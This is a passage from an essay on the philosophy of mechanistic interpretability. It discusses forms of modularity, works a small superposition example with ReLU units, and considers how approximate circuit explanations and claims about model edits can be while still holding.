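Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, sound more realist. They hold that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and they require an explanation to be causal and falsifiable.

None of these philosophers assigns a form of modularity to each of the four claims, and they might reject the assignments made here. But the assignments are compatible with both positions. Several decompositions of a network may each have equations that still hold under the relevant interventions, and a pluralist can accept them all. But if D₁ is supposed to be the network's first step, method one is a wrong account of a network that uses method two, whatever the researcher's goals.

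A stronger objection is that a mechanistic explanation does not need separable parts. Millière and Buckner's definition of such an explanation includes a mechanism's parts, their interactions and their organisation, but not the ability to change one part without changing the others. They also stress that networks spread information over many neurons and often represent more features than they have neurons (superposition). An ablation then disturbs several features at once.

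Suppose that a single unit stores two features, f₁ and f₂, which are never negative and rarely occur together:

- h = f₁ − f₂
- p = ReLU(h)
- q = ReLU(−h)

If f₁ is 3 and f₂ is 0, then h is 3, p is 3 and q is 0. If f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 2, then h is −2, p is 0 and q is 2. So when only one feature is present, p recovers the first and q the second. When both are present, they interfere. If f₁ is 3 and f₂ is 2, then h is 1, so p is 1 instead of 3 and q is 0 instead of 2.

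This is a complete explanation of how the network handles both features, and it also predicts the errors. But because h is one number, nobody can set what it records about f₁ and what it records about f₂ to every combination of values. The objection is therefore correct about independent settability, since the network, like the toaster, has causes that cannot vary separately at every point.

But the explanation still relies on equation-level modularity, because its equations, p = ReLU(h) and q = ReLU(−h), must both hold when someone overwrites h. The features don't have separate places in h, so ablating h cannot remove only one of them. An engineer could still remove the first feature's effect by editing the equation for p. Millière and Buckner describe a method that deletes one kind of information from a layer and, they suggest, leaves other causal mechanisms intact. That method could not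 remove just one of these features at h, though it might in a layer where they have separate directions.

People who propose circuits usually want to say what would have happened otherwise, which is what the second claim is about. A still weaker requirement, that an explanation only describe what happens in normal operation, is therefore usually not enough for them. It may be enough for a single run, which can be explained by listing the actual activations and the equations that produced them.

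### How close is close enough?

Trained networks are untidy, so few circuits will exactly meet any of these requirements except the first. Geiger and colleagues note that the theory of causal abstraction extends to approximate matches, and they give a reason to sometimes prefer an approximate explanation. Suppose a network behaves as method one predicts, except that it treats one pair of different items as the same. A more complicated algorithm that included this exception would match the network perfectly. But method one lets us say that the network has *misrepresented* the pair, and it may better predict the network's behavior on new inputs.

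This seems right for the second claim, as long as the researcher says how large the errors are and which interventions the figure covers. Small errors can add up, though. If each of 26 components obeyed its equation in 99% of trials and the failures were independent, all 26 would obey theirs in the same trial only 77% of the time.

Local modularity instead limits a claim to some kinds of prompt. A circuit may be exactly right for one kind and wrong for others. The original indirect-object circuit, for example, was wrong for prompts in which Mary's name appeared twice. Hausman and Woodward's requirement already allows for this, since it has to hold only within some range. A claim restricted to sentences that mention Mary once is narrower but can still be true.

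Neither concession helps the fourth claim as much. An engineer who says that an edit will change *only* one behaviour makes a claim about all the others, including those that nobody has measured. An edit that leaves 99.9% of a model's other answers unchanged still changes 1,000 in every million, and an average does not show which ones. The engineer can make a weaker claim, that the edit changed a named set of behaviours by no more than a stated margin, and test that directly.
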